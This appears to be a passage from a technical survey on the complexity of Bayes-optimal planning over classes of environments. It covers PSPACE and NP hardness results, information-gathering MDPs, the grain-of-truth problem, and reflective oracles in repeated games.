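3. In environment i, the game ends with a reward of 1 as soon as a value satisfies clause i. If no value does, the game ends with a reward of 0.

If play ends early, the agent learns something about the clause, but it has already won by then. As in the original game, the optimal value is 1 if and only if the formula is true. This holds for any positive prior weights.

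The list with its prior is a POMDP, so polynomial memory is also enough. The threshold problem for prior-weighted reward over polynomially many steps is therefore PSPACE-complete for lists of MDPs. The reachability proof by van der Vegt and colleagues, which also encodes quantified formulas, leads to the same conclusion. Suilen and colleagues note that the MDPs in that proof have no cycles, so every run ends within a limited number of steps. Bovy and colleagues report that the worst-case version is PSPACE-complete too.

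The two versions can still have different values. In the earlier formula, where the agent must set x and z before it sees y, the best average with equal weights on the three clauses is 5/6. The best worst-case guarantee is 3/4, which the agent achieves by choosing z with a fair coin toss. The least favourable prior puts weight ½ on each of the two clauses that contain z.

### Long lists, short lists and deterministic environments

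The formula game also shows that approximation is hard for long lists. If there are only "there is" variables and all clauses have equal weight, the optimal value is the largest fraction of clauses that the agent can satisfy at once. In 2001, Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause from those in which this fraction is at most slightly above 7/8. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the Bayes-optimal value of a list of MDPs to within 0.06, even if every MDP is deterministic.

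The problem is easier to approximate with the previous section's grid of beliefs when the list is short. For two MDPs, the agent's belief is a single weight, so the program needs only one row of weights for each visible state. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 2,001 evenly spaced weights, each rounding changes the weight by at most 0.00025 and the value by at most 0.005, so the total error is at most 0.1. The grid grows exponentially with the number of environments, but only linearly with the number of visible states.

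Computing the exact Bayes-optimal value is hard even for two environments. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the worst-case gap problem is NP-hard for two MDPs without cycles. The worst-case value is the minimum of the Bayes-optimal value over all prior weights. Since the Bayes-optimal value is a convex function of the prior weight, a simple search could quickly approximate this minimum if an algorithm could compute the exact value for any prior in polynomial time. This would solve the gap problem and prove that P = NP.

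Bovy and colleagues explain which types of environment become harder when they appear in a list. If the environment draws one of several deterministic POMDPs at the start, the result is also a deterministic POMDP with a random starting state, so the threshold problem stays NP-complete. The same is true of environments without observations. But a random choice among fully observed MDPs is no longer a fully observed MDP, so the complexity rises from P to PSPACE-complete. In the worst-case version, this happens even if all the MDPs have the same transitions and rewards and differ only in the labels that the agent sees, because shuffling the labels is enough to hide the state.

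### A prior makes small policies easier to find

Restricting the agent's memory creates a clearer difference between the average and the worst case. Suppose the policy may use only the current step number and observation. With a prior, some deterministic policy of this kind is optimal, so the threshold problem is NP-complete, as in the previous section. Bovy and colleagues prove that the worst-case problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals.

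Worst-case planning is difficult because the agent may have to coordinate random choices made at different times. Suppose that an agent without observations presses the left or right button twice. Environment 1 rewards left-left, and environment 2 rewards right-right. An agent that tosses one coin and remembers the result succeeds with probability ½ in each environment. An agent without memory has to toss a separate coin for each press, and the best it can guarantee is ¼. A Bayesian agent avoids this problem by pressing the button for the more probable environment twice.

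More memory can make the worst-case problem easier. For lists of k environments without observations, Bovy and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-complete if the agent has at least k memory states. The agent can then draw one of k action sequences at the start and remember which one it drew. If the number of memory states is only guaranteed to be at least some fixed fraction of k, with the fraction less than one, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals.

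### Actions that only gather information

An even simpler kind of planning remains just as hard. *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes* (Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary, 2007) studies agents whose actions never change the world. Each action is a question whose answer depends on a fixed hidden state, and asking it may carry a penalty. The agent eventually stops and receives a reward that depends on what it then knows. Medical diagnosis and the code-breaking game Mastermind are examples. Such a problem is a list of very simple MDPs, one for each hidden state, in which the visible state records only the last answer.

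Sabbadin and colleagues prove that the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of questions is at most the number of hidden states. They start from a problem that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved PSPACE-hard in 2003. In that problem, each possible answer to a question is a set of states, and the agent receives one that contains the true state, chosen at random if there are several. The agent earns a reward only if it identifies the true state with certainty within the allowed number of questions.

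Unlike an ordinary reward, this reward depends on the agent's belief. We can get the same effect with an ordinary reward by letting the agent name a state at the end and adding a large penalty for a wrong answer. Every state that is still possible has a probability above some computable minimum, so an uncertain agent's guess is wrong with more than that probability. A large enough penalty therefore makes guessing worse than giving no answer, and this penalty needs only polynomially many digits. So maximising ordinary prior-weighted reward is PSPACE-hard even if every action before the final answer only gathers information.

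Reliable answers make the problem easier. In an example from Sabbadin and colleagues, states 1 to 4 each have probability 0.2, and states 5 and 6 each have probability 0.1. The agent can ask three questions:

| Question | Groups of states that the answers separate |
|---|---|
| a | {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5}, {6} |
| b | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} |
| c | {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} |

If the agent begins with a, it identifies the state immediately with probability 0.3. Otherwise, it must also ask both c and b. Beginning with a therefore takes 2.4 questions on average, compared with 2.6 for the best plan that begins with c and 2.7 for the best plan that begins with b.

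When the hidden state determines every answer, different answers lead to separate groups of states, so a plan never uses more branches than there are states. Repeating a question also gives no new information. Optimal plans are therefore short enough to write down and check in polynomial time, so the threshold problem is in NP, and it is in fact NP-complete. Sabbadin and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the optimum.

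When answers are unreliable, the limit on the number of questions makes planning hard. If the agent can ask unlimited questions without penalty, it can repeat every question and compare the answer frequencies. It can then identify the true state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, unless another state has the same answer probabilities for every question. A program can check for such pairs of states in polynomial time.

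## Can a class of environments contain its own Bayes-optimal agent?

Most of the classes discussed so far do not contain their own Bayes-optimal agent. A Bayes-optimal policy for a class often needs more memory or computing power than any environment in the class, so none of those environments can simulate it. This becomes a problem when the environment includes other agents of the same kind, because each agent's prior then excludes what the others actually do. A reflective oracle, which answers some questions at random, makes it possible to build a class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agent.

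### Policies that are more complex than their environments

In the two-key door example, the Bayes-optimal policy counts the evidence for each environment, and no policy with finite memory can follow it exactly. A policy with finitely many memory states must be in the same state after two different leads of environment 1 over environment 2, say 10 and 20 pieces of evidence. If 15 pieces of evidence for environment 2 follow, the leads become −5 and 5, which call for different keys, but the policy uses the same key in both cases. So even a POMDP with four states can require unbounded memory.

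The mixture of all primitive-recursive environments is computable but not primitive recursive. If a loop program could approximate its predictions, another loop program could always output the percept with the lower approximate probability, as in the earlier argument about computable measures. The mixture's probability for the resulting sequence would tend to zero. But the environment that outputs this sequence would be primitive recursive, so the probability could never fall below that environment's prior weight.

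A similar argument applies to policies. For any deterministic policy π, the contrarian environment gives reward 1 whenever the agent's action differs from π's, and 0 otherwise. The earlier proof that no computable policy is near-optimal for AIXI used this environment and required only that it have positive prior weight. The same proof therefore shows that if a class includes the contrarian environment for every deterministic policy of some kind, no policy of that kind is ε-optimal for the class, for any ε below 1.

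The contrarian environment is only slightly more complex than the policy π it opposes. If a loop program computes π, a slightly longer one computes the environment. If π has M memory states, the environment needs at most 2M states to keep track of π's memory and the last reward. If π is computable but randomised, a program can estimate its action probabilities and always pick an action that π takes with probability at most 0.51. An environment that rewards only this action limits π to about half of the available reward.

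| Class | What each environment needs | What a policy for the class needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two MDPs | the visible state | sometimes unbounded memory, if exactly optimal |
| All finite POMDPs with rational parameters | finite memory | unbounded memory, even if only near-optimal (without randomising) |
| Primitive-recursive environments | a loop program | a program that is not primitive recursive, even if only near-optimal |
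| All computable measures | a program | more than any program, even if only near-optimal |
| Universal class | a program that approximates from below | more than any program, even if only near-optimal |
| Reflective class (defined below) | a program with a reflective oracle | a program with the same oracle, even if exactly optimal |

### The grain-of-truth problem

When two agents play a game, each agent's environment consists of the game and the other agent. If both plan Bayes-optimally over the primitive-recursive environments, neither policy is primitive recursive. Each agent may therefore assign zero prior weight to the environment it faces, and evidence cannot raise that weight.

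A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in an infinitely repeated game comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player is Bayes-optimal and gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the priors a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the Bayes-optimal strategies for that class.

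It is easy to find small classes of policies that contain their own Bayes-optimal policy, but adding a policy can easily remove this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every policy in the class cooperates until a certain step or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The Bayes-optimal policy has the same form, but no longer does if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action.

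To see why, suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0, with γ = 0.9. Once both players have defected in the same round, any two policies from the enlarged class keep defecting against each other. An agent that instead cooperates for two rounds as a test loses 1.9 if its opponent defects forever, but gains 17 from lasting cooperation if its opponent plays tit-for-tat. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent assigns tit-for-tat a probability above about 10 per cent, but no policy in the class ever tries it.

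Giving the agents more computing power doesn't solve the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that an agent with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, another agent with a halting oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstacle for sequence prediction with any deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle can compute the optimal predictor for the old class, but programs that use the stronger oracle form a larger class, whose optimal predictor it can't compute.

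### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may toss coins and consult the same oracle, so a question can be about the oracle's own answers. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, either answer is correct and the oracle may choose at random.

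This freedom resolves the liar paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered "yes", because the program would always output 0, and wrong if it always answered "no", because the program would always output 1. But if it gives each answer with probability ½, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and both answers are allowed. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle has to answer "yes" with probability 0.3.

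The oracle also has some freedom when a program may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer "yes" for p below 0.5 and "no" for p above 0.7. If it switches at 0.6, it effectively assigns half of the missing probability to each output. Because the oracle assigns all missing probability to outputs, every program defines a measure.

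An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions A and B. With the oracle's help, a program can compute their values V(A) and V(B) to any accuracy, and so can output 1 with probability

(V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2

The agent asks whether this probability is greater than ½ and takes A if the answer is yes and B if it is no. If the actions tie, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal, so the agent is exactly optimal without having to recognise ties. With more than two actions, it compares the best action so far with the next one.

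### How random answers block the diagonal argument

Suppose such an agent, with policy π, is certain it is in an environment designed to punish it. The environment makes the query "Does π take A with probability greater than ½?" and rewards only B if the answer is "yes" and only A if it is "no".

If π took A with probability above ½, the environment would always reward B, and an optimal policy would take B instead. The same reasoning rules out any probability below ½, so π takes A with probability exactly ½. The oracle must also give the environment each answer with probability ½, because otherwise one action would be better and π would always take it. Both actions are then worth ½, so π is optimal even in the environment built against it.

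Changing the environment's threshold only changes the probability at which the oracle's answers become random. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that reflective oracles change the model of computation, whereas ordinary randomisation doesn't make exact universal prediction of the next move possible.

The agent and this environment are playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose their actions in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the agents play.

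### Finding an oracle in the limit

The original existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues provide one by searching through tables of answers:

1. At level k, a table gives the probability of "yes" for each of the first k questions, as a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. The search runs the programs in those questions for at most k steps each, using the table in place of the oracle. It rejects the table if these runs already contradict one of its answers.
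3. It extends an accepted table to level k + 1 and changes each old entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes the test, it backtracks.

A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives tables that pass at every level, so the search can always continue. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often. The table at each level therefore eventually stops changing, and the entries converge to the answers of a reflective oracle, which makes this oracle limit computable.

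A reflective oracle, which answers questions about program outputs, is no harder to approximate than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Suppose we ask whether a program that outputs 1 once program n halts will output 1 with probability greater than ½. If n halts, the oracle must answer "yes". If n never halts, the program outputs nothing, but the oracle may still answer "yes", so that answer doesn't show that n halts.

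### What the reflective class contains

Given a reflective oracle O, the reflective class contains every environment that a program with access to O defines, after O has assigned any missing probability. We can list the class by listing the programs, without identifying which of them compute measures. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that the class contains every computable measure, whichever reflective oracle we choose. If O is limit computable, so are the conditional probabilities of every environment in the class.

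The class also contains its own Bayes mixture, and a program with access to O can compute a Bayes-optimal policy for that mixture. So if the other agents in a computable game follow such policies, the resulting environment is still in the class. Leike states this result for every lower semicomputable prior. If the weights sum to less than one, O has to fill in the missing probability. The completed mixture gives every history at least the weighted sum of the probabilities that the environments assign to it, but may not be an exact weighted average of the environments.

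If O is limit computable, so is an exactly optimal action. Every action the policy takes with positive probability is optimal, so a program can approximate the policy's probabilities and keep its current action until that action's estimated probability falls too low. By contrast, for at least one universal machine, AIXI has no limit-computable optimal policy. The reflective agent is still uncomputable, because its class includes the contrarian environment for every computable policy.

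### Convergence in known and unknown games

The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to the reflective class but did not construct the required class of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues construct this class and prove the result for computable, infinitely repeated games in which each player knows their own payoffs and observes the others' actions. In these games, Bayes-optimal players eventually play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they do not know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles to more than two output symbols and apply them to an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

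Bayes-optimal players may fail to reach equilibrium if they do not know the game, even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The agent that wins when the coins match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its play, but each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect zero reward forever if it deviates.

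Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows an optimal policy for that environment until little discount weight remains, and then draws again. In any computable game, if all agents do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. The guarantee applies only to histories that arise in play, because the agents may never learn what would happen in others. The computability proof also requires that the prior weights sum to one and that a program with the oracle can compute them to any accuracy.

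Earlier impossibility theorems do not contradict these results, because the reflective class violates their assumptions. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomised strategy, the class also contains a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the original takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy with no such counterpart. At step t, it queries the oracle for the t-th program's action and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, so at some step it takes an action that Wyeth and colleagues' strategy never takes.

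Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that convergence fails if the payoffs are perturbed by small random amounts from a continuous distribution, because exact ties between actions then have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class doesn't allow arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the mixture so that two actions tie exactly. Excluding arbitrary real payoffs is also a limitation, because payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never computable with a fixed oracle.

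A grain of truth need not lead to a Nash equilibrium if agents treat their own choices as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses also cover their own actions. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

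### A shared oracle with no error bound

The reflective class depends on the oracle, and the theorems about several agents assume that all the agents use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real players, but more plausible for an agent predicting itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture. Any measure is computable with a suitable reflective oracle, so some reflective oracles are not even limit computable. It is an open question whether any noncomputable measure belongs to the class for every oracle.

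Limit computability also provides no error bound at any finite time. Once the search has settled on its final table for level 10, every entry is within 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) of its limit. But however many steps the search has run, it may still backtrack past level 10. No other search can provide a computable error bound, because such a bound would make the oracle computable, and no reflective oracle is computable.
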